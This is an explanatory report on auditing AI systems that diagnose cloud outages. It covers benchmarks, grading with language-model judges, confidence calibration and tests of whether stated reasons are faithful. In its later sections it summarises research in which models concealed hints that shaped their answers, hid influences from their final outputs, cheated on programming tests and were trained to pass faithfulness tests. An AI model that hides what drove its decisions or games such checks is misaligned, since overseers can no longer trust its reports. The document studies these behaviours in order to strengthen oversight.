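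The next explanation came closest to locating the fault. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) reports that Microsoft had traced the problem to the process that establishes secure connections, which became overwhelmed and stopped the servers from handling requests. Lamanna later described tasks queuing for the same resource inside an internal process. The mark of 2 assumes that both accounts describe the same process. Microsoft had found what was failing inside the servers, but not the July fix that caused the failure.

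The Korea Times' *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* reports that on 13 November Microsoft blamed "an issue during an earlier network capacity upgrade". This was right in one important respect, because an old change had lain dormant until something exposed it. The statement also mentions a "recent network change", which could be the shift of Teams traffic. But later accounts describe the old change as a Windows fix for the gateway servers. If Microsoft installed that fix as part of a capacity upgrade, location and type both deserve 2 marks. If not, the company named the wrong change. The statement came later than the one about secure connections and sounded more final, but it scores lower because it was less specific and offered no evidence.

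Lamanna's summary of 16 November agrees with the final report on the main points, but this is weak confirmation because both came from Microsoft. Lamanna also attributed the failure of the barriers between regions to "a separate issue" without describing it, so that part of the explanation had no supporting evidence.

Another grader could reasonably change several of these marks by one, so an audit needs two people to grade independently, as they do when deciding whether an outage occurred.

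### Right answers with missing evidence

Researchers can grade causes more precisely when they create the failures themselves. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven language models on 754 faults of 57 types. They injected the faults into two demonstration systems, an online shop made up of 11 small services (OnlineBoutique) and a booking system with 41 (TrainTicket). Both run on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs across many machines.

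Injecting the same fault twice rarely produces exactly the same symptoms, so two models that investigate live systems may see different evidence. Wang and colleagues avoided this by injecting each fault once, confirming that it had taken effect, and saving the outputs of 12 diagnostic tools. A model receives a description of the symptom and decides which tools to use and what to run them on. The benchmark responds with the saved outputs. It stores an average of 599 per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. The model then chooses a faulty component and a fault type from lists of allowed answers.

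| | OnlineBoutique | TrainTicket |
|---|---|---|
| **Average accuracy of the eleven models** | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| **Best accuracy** | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| **GPT-5: right answer, incomplete evidence** | 33.1% of cases | 29.4% of cases |

An answer counts as accurate here only if both the component and the fault type are right. The figures for GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, are shares of all cases, including those it got wrong. No model was right in more than 78 per cent of cases on OnlineBoutique or 68 per cent on TrainTicket, so at least 42 per cent of GPT-5's correct answers on OnlineBoutique and 43 per cent on TrainTicket lacked complete evidence.

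To judge completeness, annotators listed the facts that a full diagnosis of each case must establish, which they called milestones, and the tool outputs that could establish each one. A rule then combines the milestones. For example:

complete = M1 and (M2 or (M3 and M4))

The model has to establish M1, and then either M2 alone or both M3 and M4, because engineers can reach the same conclusion by different routes. The annotations also record which facts should be established before others. In one TrainTicket case, payments fail because a database is read-only. The model has to discover that the payment service depends on the order service, then find the rejected changes in the order service's logs. If it names the read-only database without looking at those logs, it could be right, but it hasn't checked that the database caused the failure.

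A correct diagnosis based on incomplete evidence is not always a lucky guess. The annotators required a complete chain of evidence from the symptom to the mechanism, which is more than a model needs to choose the most likely answer from a list. An experienced engineer might also skip a step. But engineers who receive an unsupported diagnosis must either trust it or repeat the investigation, and they cannot tell from accuracy alone how often this will happen. When Wang and colleagues changed the software around the same model (GLM-5.1), accuracy stayed similar but the share of complete investigations varied substantially. A provider could therefore switch to a design that gathers less evidence without a visible drop in its published accuracy.

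The scores probably overstate how well these models would explain a large Azure outage. Just over half of the cases (391 of 754) belong to categories that the benchmark rates as easy, and the models did worst on slow performance and faulty code. The test cluster had four machines. Wang and colleagues also dropped 46 of 800 planned faults because the faults did not produce stable or diagnosable symptoms, and kept only cases in which the tools revealed every necessary fact. Real monitoring often misses some of those facts, as happened in the West US outage of July 2026. The November outage would not fit the benchmark's format, because it needed a defect and several conditions together, and nobody could have put the defect on a list of allowed answers before the outage happened.

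### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the model's own mistakes from those of the software around it. They gave six open-source models alerts already extracted from the telemetry, along with a map of the system's components and dependencies. The failures came from two existing collections, GAIA and OpenRCA. Each model worked in three ways: answering at once, planning an investigation and then carrying it out, or deciding each step after seeing the result of the last. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time, or about seven minutes each.

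A model had to return a ranked list of possible faults, each with a location, a type, a written justification and a propagation path. The path is the route by which the fault spread between components, so it corresponds to much of the mechanism mark. For example, a disk fault might slow a database, which delays the order service and causes customers' payments to fail. If a model identifies the disk fault but gives a path that leads directly from the disk to the payment service, the location and type are right but the path is wrong. Engineers who relied on that answer might not check the order service.

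Riddell and colleagues also examined the steps each model wrote before its answer. They sorted the errors into 16 kinds of reasoning failure and found that some of these kinds predict whether the final answer is right. When nobody has established an incident's true cause, an auditor could look for failures that usually accompany wrong answers and investigate those cases further. Checking whether the written steps led to the answer requires a separate test of faithfulness.

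To study reasoning alone, Riddell and colleagues removed the task of finding the important alerts among enormous amounts of telemetry, which production systems have to do. They also assumed a single fault behind each set of alerts. A model that reasons well under these conditions could still fail in production because it never receives the decisive alert.

### Tests on real incidents

*CloudIR-Bench* instead uses real incidents from public reports by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, Atlassian and GitHub. It leaves out Amazon's cloud because only 17 reports were found. Models were given a description of each incident and asked for the cause and the remedy.

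Reports written after an incident often state the cause in the summary, so the compilers deleted sentences that revealed it. This is necessary, but it cannot remove all the hindsight. An engineer who knows that a load balancer failed will probably mention the symptoms that point to it and leave out the misleading ones. During the November outage, by contrast, the first descriptions emphasised high load. An auditor can make the test more realistic by giving the system only notices and telemetry from the first 30 minutes.

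Public incidents can also be poor tests because the model's training data may include the report, so the model could repeat the published cause without diagnosing the incident. The auditor should use incidents that occurred after the model's training data ends and check that the system cannot find the report through web search.

An answer that misses the cause can still score well on shared wording, as one did in *CloudIR-Bench*. To see how, suppose the recorded cause is "A configuration change in a load balancer caused file uploads to fail for some users", and a scorer calculates F1 from the words that an answer shares with it.

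| Answer | Words | Shared words | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"A database problem caused file uploads to fail for some users"** | 11 | 9 | 69% |
| **"Someone gave the load balancer the wrong settings"** | 8 | 2 | 17% |

The wrong answer scores four times as high as the right one because most of the recorded sentence describes the symptom, which was already in the incident description given to the model. More advanced measures compare meanings instead of exact words, but an answer that repeats the symptom will still resemble the record. Riddell and colleagues add that similarity scores can conceal diagnoses that are partly wrong. An auditor who has to use such a score should first delete the symptom from both the answer and the record.

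People also disagree about what a report gives as the cause. Two annotators independently marked the summary, cause and remedy in each *CloudIR-Bench* report, then settled their differences by discussion. Their initial agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 to 0.91 for the Azure and Google reports but only 0.63 to 0.64 for those from GitHub and Atlassian. A model's answer may therefore sometimes lose marks because the report itself is unclear.

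### Using an AI model as the grader

Reading thousands of explanations is slow, so researchers increasingly have a language model grade them (LLM-as-a-judge). Riddell and colleagues used one to label reasoning failures in their runs, and had people rate its work. In an audit, the judge would receive the final review, the system's explanation and the definition of one mark at a time. It should quote the passage that supports each mark so a person can check the mark quickly.

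The usual way to test a judge is to measure how often it agrees with human graders, but a high overall figure can hide a serious weakness. In this invented test, people and a judge grade the same 200 explanations:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: correct** | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| **People: wrong** | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| **Total** | 174 | 26 | 200 |

The judge agrees with people in 178 of 200 cases, or 89 per cent, with a kappa of 0.60. Yet it accepts 18 of the 40 wrong explanations, which are the ones auditors most need to find. It also overstates the system's accuracy, rating 87 per cent of explanations correct when the human figure is 80 per cent.

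An auditor who knows these error rates can correct for them:

true share correct = (share the judge accepts − a) / (b − a)

Here a is the share of wrong explanations that the judge accepts (45 per cent) and b is the share of correct ones that it accepts (97.5 per cent). If the judge accepts 90 per cent of a new batch, the estimated share of correct explanations is (0.90 − 0.45) / (0.975 − 0.45), or 86 per cent. Because a comes from only 40 cases and could plausibly be from 31 to 60 per cent, the true share is between about 80 and 89 per cent. Anyone testing a judge should therefore grade extra wrong explanations, even if the system produces few of them.

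A judge is least reliable when it tends to make the same mistakes as the system. This is likely if both use the same underlying model, or if developers trained both on the same incident history. If too many incidents in that history are wrongly attributed to rollouts, the judge will tend to accept the same error from the system. Giving the judge a post-incident review helps only if the cause in the review did not come from the system.

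The auditor can look for blind spots that the judge shares with the system by asking engineers to write plausible wrong explanations for the 40 incidents that the system got wrong. If the judge accepts 18 of the system's errors but only 6 of the engineers', the system's errors are harder for this judge to catch. They may be more persuasive to any grader, so the auditor can then show both sets to people and to a judge from another developer. If those graders reject most of the system's errors, the original judge probably shares the system's blind spots.

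Some checks need no judge. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, software compares a model's use of diagnostic tools with the list of acceptable evidence. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, helped write the fault descriptions and injection plans, which could have introduced errors, but the researchers kept a fault only after checking on a running cluster that it was active and had the expected effects. An auditor can likewise use AI to prepare more test cases than people could write, provided that something other than an AI model's opinion confirms the answers.

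### Whether stated confidence can be trusted

Engineers often have to act on a suspected cause before anyone can confirm it, so it helps if the system states how confident it is. Its confidence is calibrated if about 80 per cent of the causes it states with 80 per cent confidence are right. The figures below are invented, and the ranges are Wilson intervals.

| Stated confidence | Causes | Correct | Share correct | 95% range |
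|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 50 | 31 | 62% | 48–74% |
| **80%** | 100 | 66 | 66% | 56–75% |
| **95%** | 50 | 40 | 80% | 67–89% |

This system is well calibrated at 60 per cent but overconfident above that, since neither of the upper two ranges includes the stated figure. If a provider automatically reversed every rollout that the system named as the cause with at least 90 per cent confidence, one in five of those reversals would be based on a wrong cause. The provider could correct for this by treating a stated 95 per cent as 80 per cent, but it would have to repeat the test after every update to the system.

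The auditor must decide in advance what counts as correct. In the table, a cause might count as correct only if it earned full marks for both location and type. If 79 of the 100 causes in the middle row had the right location, the system would be well calibrated about the fault's location but overconfident about its type. A provider could then rely on the stated confidence to choose which team to call, but not to choose a repair.

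If only one of three rollouts can have started an outage, the probabilities the system gives them should add up to no more than 100 per cent. But a defect and its trigger can both be causes, as in November, so a system could be right to give each of them 90 per cent.

Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time, and always reports 70 per cent, is perfectly calibrated but never helps an engineer to tell a strong diagnosis from a weak one. The Brier score measures both calibration and how well the stated probabilities separate correct causes from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between each cause's stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. The system that always reports 70 per cent scores 0.21. A system that is also right 70 per cent of the time, but accurately reports 95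 per cent for half its causes and 45 per cent for the rest, scores 0.15.

Auditors should grade the confidence figure the system gave when it first stated the cause, because by the end of an outage it has data on which repairs worked, and high confidence is easy to justify. A service may have too few outages in a year to fill such a table. Injected faults can supply more cases, but they should go in a separate table, because a system that is well calibrated on simple test faults may be badly overconfident about a failure like the one in November.

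## Testing whether the stated reason produced the decision

A monitoring system can name the right cause, report its confidence accurately and still misdescribe how it reached its decision. An auditor can check the stated cause against the service's records, but those records can't confirm the stated reason, because it describes what happened inside the monitoring system.

A stated reason can be true and sensible but still unfaithful. If a system declares an outage and cites a rising error rate, engineers may find that the rate rose, even though something else led the system to declare the outage.

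Grading the text of an explanation cannot reveal whether the stated reason produced the decision. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade medical reasoning, points out that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why the model stated it. A model can give a complete and correct explanation that played no part in its answer. Similarly, the completeness scores in Cloud-OpsBench show that a model consulted the right logs but not that it relied on them. To find out what produced a decision, an auditor has to change something and see whether the decision changes.

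### Three ways to produce a reason

Some systems take the stated reason directly from the rule that made the decision. Microsoft's monitor that raises an incident when more than 4 per cent of calls have failed in an hour could report "5.2 per cent of calls failed". That reason is faithful by design if the message uses the same figures as the rule. However, this guarantee doesn't cover how the rule's inputs were produced. The state-based rule that Mate and colleagues tested could accurately report that the outage probability had stayed near 0.5 for an hour, but a separate model calculated that probability, and the report wouldn't explain how. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a similar approach in which a language model translates a question into a short program, which then works out the answer. The program's steps produce the answer, but they don't explain why the model wrote that program.

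Many detectors have no readable rule. According to *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), most methods that search cloud events for anomalies rely on deep neural networks, and their decisions are not interpretable. An attribution method can estimate how much each input contributed to such a detector's output. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) adds three of these methods to KAIROS, a neural network that looks for attacks in a computer's activity records. One searches for a small set of events that is enough to reproduce the network's high anomaly score.

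A reason given by an attribution method is always calculated from the model that made the decision, whereas a written explanation might not be. But the result is still an estimate. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that slightly different starting points could lead a method to select different events, especially when several events carried the same information.

The third design uses a language model to write the reason. If the model writes it after the decision, as in a system built like Microsoft's Oasis, the text cannot have produced the decision, although it may still describe it accurately. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) proposes asking the language model whether an action was justified, instead of why the software chose it, or having it compare the action with the next-best one. Nobody had tested these remedies when the paper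 appeared. They might expose bad decisions, but if the language model has no access to the decision process, its account of what produced those decisions would still be a guess.

Many recent language models instead write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model generates each word from the words before it. But the model can also use the original evidence directly, so it can write one argument and base its answer on another. Writing the reason first therefore does not guarantee faithfulness either.

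*Project Ariadne* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one, has the agent redo every later step, and compares the final answers. If a system wrote "Errors began after the rollout arrived", the auditor could change "after" to "before" and have the system redo the later steps. If the decision changed, that would suggest the step had affected it. An unchanged decision would be harder to interpret, because the system may have detected that the altered step contradicted the telemetry.

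Since Microsoft has not disclosed which design Brain uses, an auditor could not take any of these guarantees for granted.

### Removing the evidence and running the decision again

The simplest check, which needs no replay, is to look for the cited evidence in the saved inputs, because a system cannot have relied on an alert it never received. Riddell and colleagues count fabricated evidence like this as one of their 16 kinds of reasoning failure.

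If the evidence exists, the auditor replays the decision from the decision record, with the software that acts on determinations disconnected:

1. Run the system on the unchanged inputs and confirm that it reaches the original decision.
2. Remove the cited evidence and run it again.
3. Put the cited evidence back, remove everything else, and run it again.
4. Restore everything, then remove other signals that might have mattered, one at a time.

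Two formulas summarise the results. Here s is the system's outage score and E is the evidence under test:

removal effect = s(all evidence) − s(all evidence except E)

sufficiency gap = s(all evidence) − s(E alone)

If the system relied heavily on E, removing it should lower the score a lot. If E was enough for the decision, the sufficiency gap should be small. In this invented example, the system declares an outage at any score above 0.50, and it gave the error rate as its reason:

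| Evidence available | Outage score | Change from 0.91 | Declares an outage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything** | 0.91 | – | Yes |
| **Everything except the cited error rate** | 0.88 | −0.03 | Yes |
| **The error rate alone** | 0.30 | −0.61 | No |
| **Everything except an uncited signal that a rollout was in progress** | 0.35 | −0.56 | No |

The score of 0.88 means that the system would have declared the outage without the error rate, although another signal may have supplied the same information.

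The score of 0.30 means that the error rate was not sufficient either. Its own contribution depends on the score when every signal is normal. If that baseline is 0.28, the error rate adds only 0.02. If it is 0.05, the error rate adds 0.25, which is a real influence but too weak to cause a declaration.

Without the rollout signal, adding all the other evidence to the error rate raised the score only from 0.30 to 0.35, which shows that the system needed that signal. The stated reason did not mention it, so the reason is at best seriously incomplete.

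These four runs do not show that the rollout signal was enough by itself, so the auditor should also test it alone. A score of 0.85 would mean the system was close to treating any rollout as an outage. A score of 0.40 would mean it also needed signs of trouble, so "the service deteriorated during a rollout" would be a more faithful reason.

When a stated reason includes several pieces of evidence, the auditor can remove them one at a time and check whether the decision changes. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) applied this test to the reasoning steps that language models gave for 100 medical exam questions. It defines causal density as the average share of steps whose removal changes the answer. If a monitoring system cites five signals and two of the five removals reverse its decision, the causal density for that case is 40 per cent.

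The study also counts separately how often a removal makes a correct answer wrong and how often it corrects a wrong one. The corrections are particularly useful in an audit because if a false alarm disappears when the auditor removes one signal, engineers know which signal to investigate.

### Repeating the run

A score may vary between runs on identical inputs. Suppose an auditor repeats the unchanged case 20 times and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.028 (0.02 × √2), so chance could easily explain the drop from 0.91 to 0.88 but not the drop of 0.56.

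More runs would show whether the smaller effect is real. With 20 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference would fall to 0.006 (0.02 × √(2/20)). An average drop of 0.03 would then almost certainly be real, but it would still be too small to affect the decision.

Reloading a saved case may also change the result, for instance if the software handles old data differently. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which studies why AI agents fail at tasks, returns an agent to an earlier point, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It then repeats the procedure with the agent's original action as a placebo, to account for the effect of the restart, random variation, and the agent's chance of recovering without help.

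An auditor can apply the same idea to a system that returns only a decision:

effect of removal = share of placebo runs that declare − share of altered runs that declare

Suppose the system declares an outage in 19 of 20 placebo runs, 18 of 20 runs without the error rate, and 3 of 20 runs without the rollout signal. Removing the error rate then lowers the declaration rate by 5 percentage points, and removing the rollout signal lowers it by 80.

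When replaying a decision, the auditor should also keep the original wording of the instruction to explain it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that asking a language model for an explanation can make its answers less accurate. A replay without that request might therefore test a different decision process.

### Using the reason to predict the next decision

A faithful reason should help someone predict what the system will do in a similar case. In the worked example, a reader who believes the stated reason will expect the system not to declare an outage if the error rate returns to normal, but it still declares one. The reader will also expect it to declare an outage if no rollout is in progress, but it does not. A reader who ignored the reason and guessed that the system would repeat its original decision would have been right in the first case and wrong in the second.

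Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a measure called normalized simulatability gain:

gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose readers correctly predict 70 of 100 new decisions without the system's reasons and 79 with them. The gain is 9 out of a possible 30, or 30 per cent. A negative result means the reasons misled the readers.

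Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on tasks such as predicting heart disease or whether an employee would leave. A panel of five models, at least three of which were also among the 18, then predicted the tested models' answers to 7,000 altered cases, with and without seeing the explanation of the original answer. Every tested model's explanations improved the predictions, by 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide, but even the best explanations fell almost two-thirds short of the possible improvement.

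Averages also hide some very bad explanations. In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the vehicle continue and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it intervened.

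Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped predictors more, even when the other model was stronger. An auditor could run a similar test by asking an unrelated model to explain a monitoring system's decisions. If those explanations helped readers predict the system's decisions as much as its own stated reasons did, the stated reasons would probably contain little inside knowledge.

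*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations helped both people and model judges predict a model's behavior, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the altered cases. The auditor should therefore choose the altered cases before reading the stated reasons, and include some changes that should affect the decision and some that should not.

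An auditor can also ask the system to predict the smallest change that would have reversed its decision, then make that change and replay the case. For example, if the system answers that it would not have declared an incident at an error rate of 1 per cent, a single replay at that rate can prove it wrong. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates such answers on whether the change reverses the model's decision, how small it is, and whether it involves evidence that people consider relevant.

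### Planting an irrelevant cue

Removal tests find only the influences that the auditor thinks to remove. In a cue test, the auditor adds a known influence and checks whether the system discloses it. The cue might be a randomly generated reference number that contains "SEV1", a common label for the most serious incidents. The number is unrelated to the service's health, so it should not affect the decision.

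Suppose an auditor runs 200 borderline cases. The system declares an outage in 60 of them without the cue and in 100 with it. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, show how to calculate the smallest share of declarations that the cue must have caused:

total effect = share declared with the cue − share declared without it = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

minimum share caused by the cue = total effect / share declared with the cue = 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%

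At least 40 of the 100 declarations therefore happened because of the reference number, although the auditor cannot tell which ones. If only 10 of the stated reasons mention the number, the system disclosed that influence in at most a quarter of those cases.

The true share can be much higher than the minimum. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model follows a hint 80 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses among four answers. It gives the hinted answer in 85 per cent of cases with the hint and 25 per cent without it. The formula gives a minimum of 71 per cent, but the hint caused 94 per cent of the hinted answers. The minimum is closer to the true share when the system seldom makes the decision without the cue, so the auditor should choose such cases.

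A system could pass this test by mentioning every number in the file. Guan and colleagues guard against this by having a second model judge whether the cue influenced each decision. They tell the judge that the cue was present in every case, even when it was not, so the judge cannot tell from its instructions which cases contained it. The basic score is the share of influenced cases that the judge classifies correctly multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases that it classifies correctly. A judge that is right about 80 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second scores 0.72, while random guessing scores 0.25. For cue tests, the researchers adjust the first share, because they know only the minimum number of influenced cases.

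If the cue changes no decisions, the test provides no information about disclosure. Mayne and colleagues argue that this will happen more often as models improve and become harder to mislead.

### How often language models mention what influenced them

Research before 2025 showed that the reasons a model states may not be what produced its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two influential studies from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models could follow superficial cues in a question while giving other reasons for their answers. Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the models could still reach the right answer.

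Anthropic's Yanda Chen and colleagues extended this work in 2025 to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to Young's summary, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a leaked answer, and examined the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but disclosed them less than 2 per cent of the time.

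In 2026, Young repeated the main experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relationship to model size.

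DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. An auditor therefore can't treat the rate from one test as a fixed property of a model.

The scoring method matters as much as the hints. Young mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords, counted any match as an acknowledgement, and sent the remaining cases to three other models.

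| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the word search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| **"You chose this answer before"** | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| **An expert's opinion** | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| **An answer hidden in the question's data** | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| **The automatic grader's expected answer** | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| **An answer obtained without permission** | 79.4% | 88.4% |

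The expert's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. A model can mention a professor's view and then present its answer as independent work. A word search would count that as disclosure, even though the model hasn't disclosed the professor's influence. In an audit, people should decide what counts as disclosure and check a sample of the scores.

The hint with the lowest rate in the main scoring is also the most relevant to a system like Brain, which consults past incidents. Such a system might repeat an earlier conclusion about a service and justify it with fresh evidence. An auditor can test for this by inserting a false record of an earlier decision into a saved case.

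Young also searched the models' private reasoning separately from their final answers. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5 per cent of cases, while the final answers did so in about 28.6 per cent. These figures are rough because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is large and appeared in all 12 models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A short reason on an incident ticket is closer to a final answer than to private reasoning, so the auditor should ask for the full reasoning as well.

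Auditors may be unable to read a monitoring system's full reasoning if its provider uses another company's model. Guan and colleagues left Gemini 2.5 and 3 and the Claude 4 series out of their comparison because the developers' interfaces supplied only summaries of the models' reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises Guan and colleagues' findings from 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Besides planting cues, they used problems with only a few valid solutions and tasks whose outcome revealed misconduct, such as programming tests that a model could pass only by cheating. Most models were "fairly monitorable", and longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. Reading the reasoning was much more informative than watching only actions and answers. But monitorability scores were very low in a test of whether the reasoning revealed a tendency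 to agree with the user.

Follow-up questions such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way?" also helped, but less so when the judge could read only the model's reply and not the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. An auditor could ask a monitoring system similar questions right after a decision and check the replies by replay. OpenAI has released many of the evaluations and the scoring code, but some rely on private data.

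Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful reasoning also occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found it in answers to ordinary questions, partly by looking for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions and changed their arguments to justify it. An auditor could ask a system whether region A is less healthy than region B, then whether B is less healthy than A. If it answers yes both times and supports each answer with different evidence, at least one of the explanations is probably a rationalisation.

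All these rates come from models released by early 2026, and most were measured on exam questions or similar tasks. They show that an auditor should test a monitoring system's stated reasons, but they cannot be used as that system's error rate.

### Tests on systems that read telemetry

Microsoft's July post does not mention any test of whether Brain's reasons are faithful. *Walk the Talk* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested software closer to the kind that systems like Brain contain. It examined four log anomaly detectors that assign each log event an attention score, which people often read as the event's importance. The researchers removed the highest-scoring event and checked whether the detector's confidence changed in the direction they expected.

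On logs from a supercomputer, the four detectors had "support rates" from 40.42 to 71.37 per cent, with an average of 61.31 per cent. These figures are ambiguous because the paper's text defines an event as supporting a detection if removing it raises the detector's confidence. That is the reverse of the ordinary meaning and of the formula the researchers used to train their own detector. On average, about 39 per cent of removals failed to lower confidence if the researchers measured support as in the formula, or 61 per cent raised it if they followed the text. Under either reading, attention is an unreliable guide to which events mattered, and the measure also leaves out the size of the change in confidence.

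*TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026) found that the causes a language model named did not always match the evidence it cited. The researchers injected four kinds of fault into a small test cluster and asked the model for the cause and supporting evidence. One fault was a network policy that blocked all outgoing traffic. In all 25 analyses of this fault, the model never cited the policy, only symptoms or irrelevant lines. It still named the cause correctly in 10 of the 15 analyses that used the standard settings.

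Patel and colleagues infer that the model used the policy without citing it. This is plausible because the model found the cause in all five analyses that gathered evidence from the whole cluster and in only two of the five analyses limited to one part of a program. But the model could also have guessed the cause from the symptoms. Rerunning the model without the line about the policy would help distinguish the two explanations.

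Riddell and colleagues withheld evidence, but they measured accuracy, not faithfulness. Without metrics, models typically located the fault correctly 7 to 15 percentage points less often. Without traces, which record how requests pass between services, some results improved. Evidence can therefore influence a decision by making it worse. An auditor should measure any change in the decision, not just a loss of accuracy, because a faithful reason would include the evidence that misled the system.

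*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a diagnostic system on 66 real incidents. The system records its evidence, competing explanations and unresolved conflicts, and the researchers scored this process separately from the answer. This record gives an auditor more statements to test, but a good process score does not prove that the recorded process produced the answer.

### What the tests can miss

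Removing evidence can create a case that would never occur in practice. A service with its error rate missing from the data looks like one whose monitoring has failed, and the system may respond to that apparent failure rather than to the loss of what the error rate showed. *Vision* (2026), which measures faithfulness by the average change in a model's output when its explanatory inputs change, likewise warns that the test depends on valid alterations.

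The auditor can reduce this problem by replacing the evidence with realistic values. Mayne and colleagues took their altered cases from real records that differed from the original in no more than two features. For a monitoring system, the auditor could use the error rate from the same hour a week earlier and change closely related signals to match. Several replacements are better than one, because a score that stays between 0.86 and 0.89 with ten different normal error rates shows that the finding does not depend on an unusual substitute. Rare outages may have few similar real records, so results for those cases will remain less certain.

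Duplicate signals cause a different error. If the system receives both the error rate and the number of failed requests, removing either one may change nothing because the other carries the same information. The auditor should remove them together. In the worked example, a score of 0.86 without both would mean failures had little influence on the decision. A score of 0.40 would mean the decision did depend on evidence of failures, so the stated reason was partly right but omitted the rollout.

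Testing every combination of signals soon becomes impractical. Ten signals have 45 pairs and more than 1,000 possible combinations, and Brain presumably receives far more than ten. The auditor can use the dependency map and past correlations to group signals that tend to move together, then test the groups. This will find the most obvious duplicates but may miss signals that become related only during an outage.

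The most serious objection is that a system can pass every test and still give unfaithful reasons. The tests measure whether inputs, explanations and decisions are consistent, not what happened inside the model. Two different internal processes could behave identically in every case the auditor tried. Developers can also train a system to pass a particular test. He et al. trained their detector to lose confidence when they removed its top-scoring event, and its support rate on the supercomputer logs was 82.74 per cent. The training may have made the detector's attention scores more faithful, but a removal test cannot independently confirm this. A sufficiency or cue test would be better evidence.

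The tests are still useful, although this objection limits what a pass means. One clear failure can show that a stated reason is false or incomplete, and a reason that passes several kinds of test has fewer ways to be wrong. The auditor should report which tests the system passed, on how many cases and with what margin of error, instead of certifying its reasons as faithful.

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look there for further evidence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who found that internal measurements taken before a model wrote any reasoning could predict its use of a hint as well as another model that read the full reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate internal activity into words at each step of the reasoning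 and train a classifier to detect where the written account diverges from that activity. These methods can reveal influences that the text omits, but their interpretations of internal activity need testing too.

### Whether correct decisions are enough

An operator might reasonably care only whether the system is right. If 95 per cent of its declarations are correct, engineers can respond to them without knowing how it decides. Guan and colleagues make the more moderate argument that most practical purposes require only outputs from which a monitor can identify the property that matters, not reasoning that faithfully reflects everything inside a model. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, similarly measure whether people can follow a model's reasoning and whether it contains everything they would need to reach the same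 answer.

This is persuasive for narrow questions. An auditor who wants to know whether a system relied on the rollout signal does not need a complete account of the system's calculations. But the system's stated reason still has to be accurate about that signal, and even a clear, complete argument for declaring an incident can leave the signal out.

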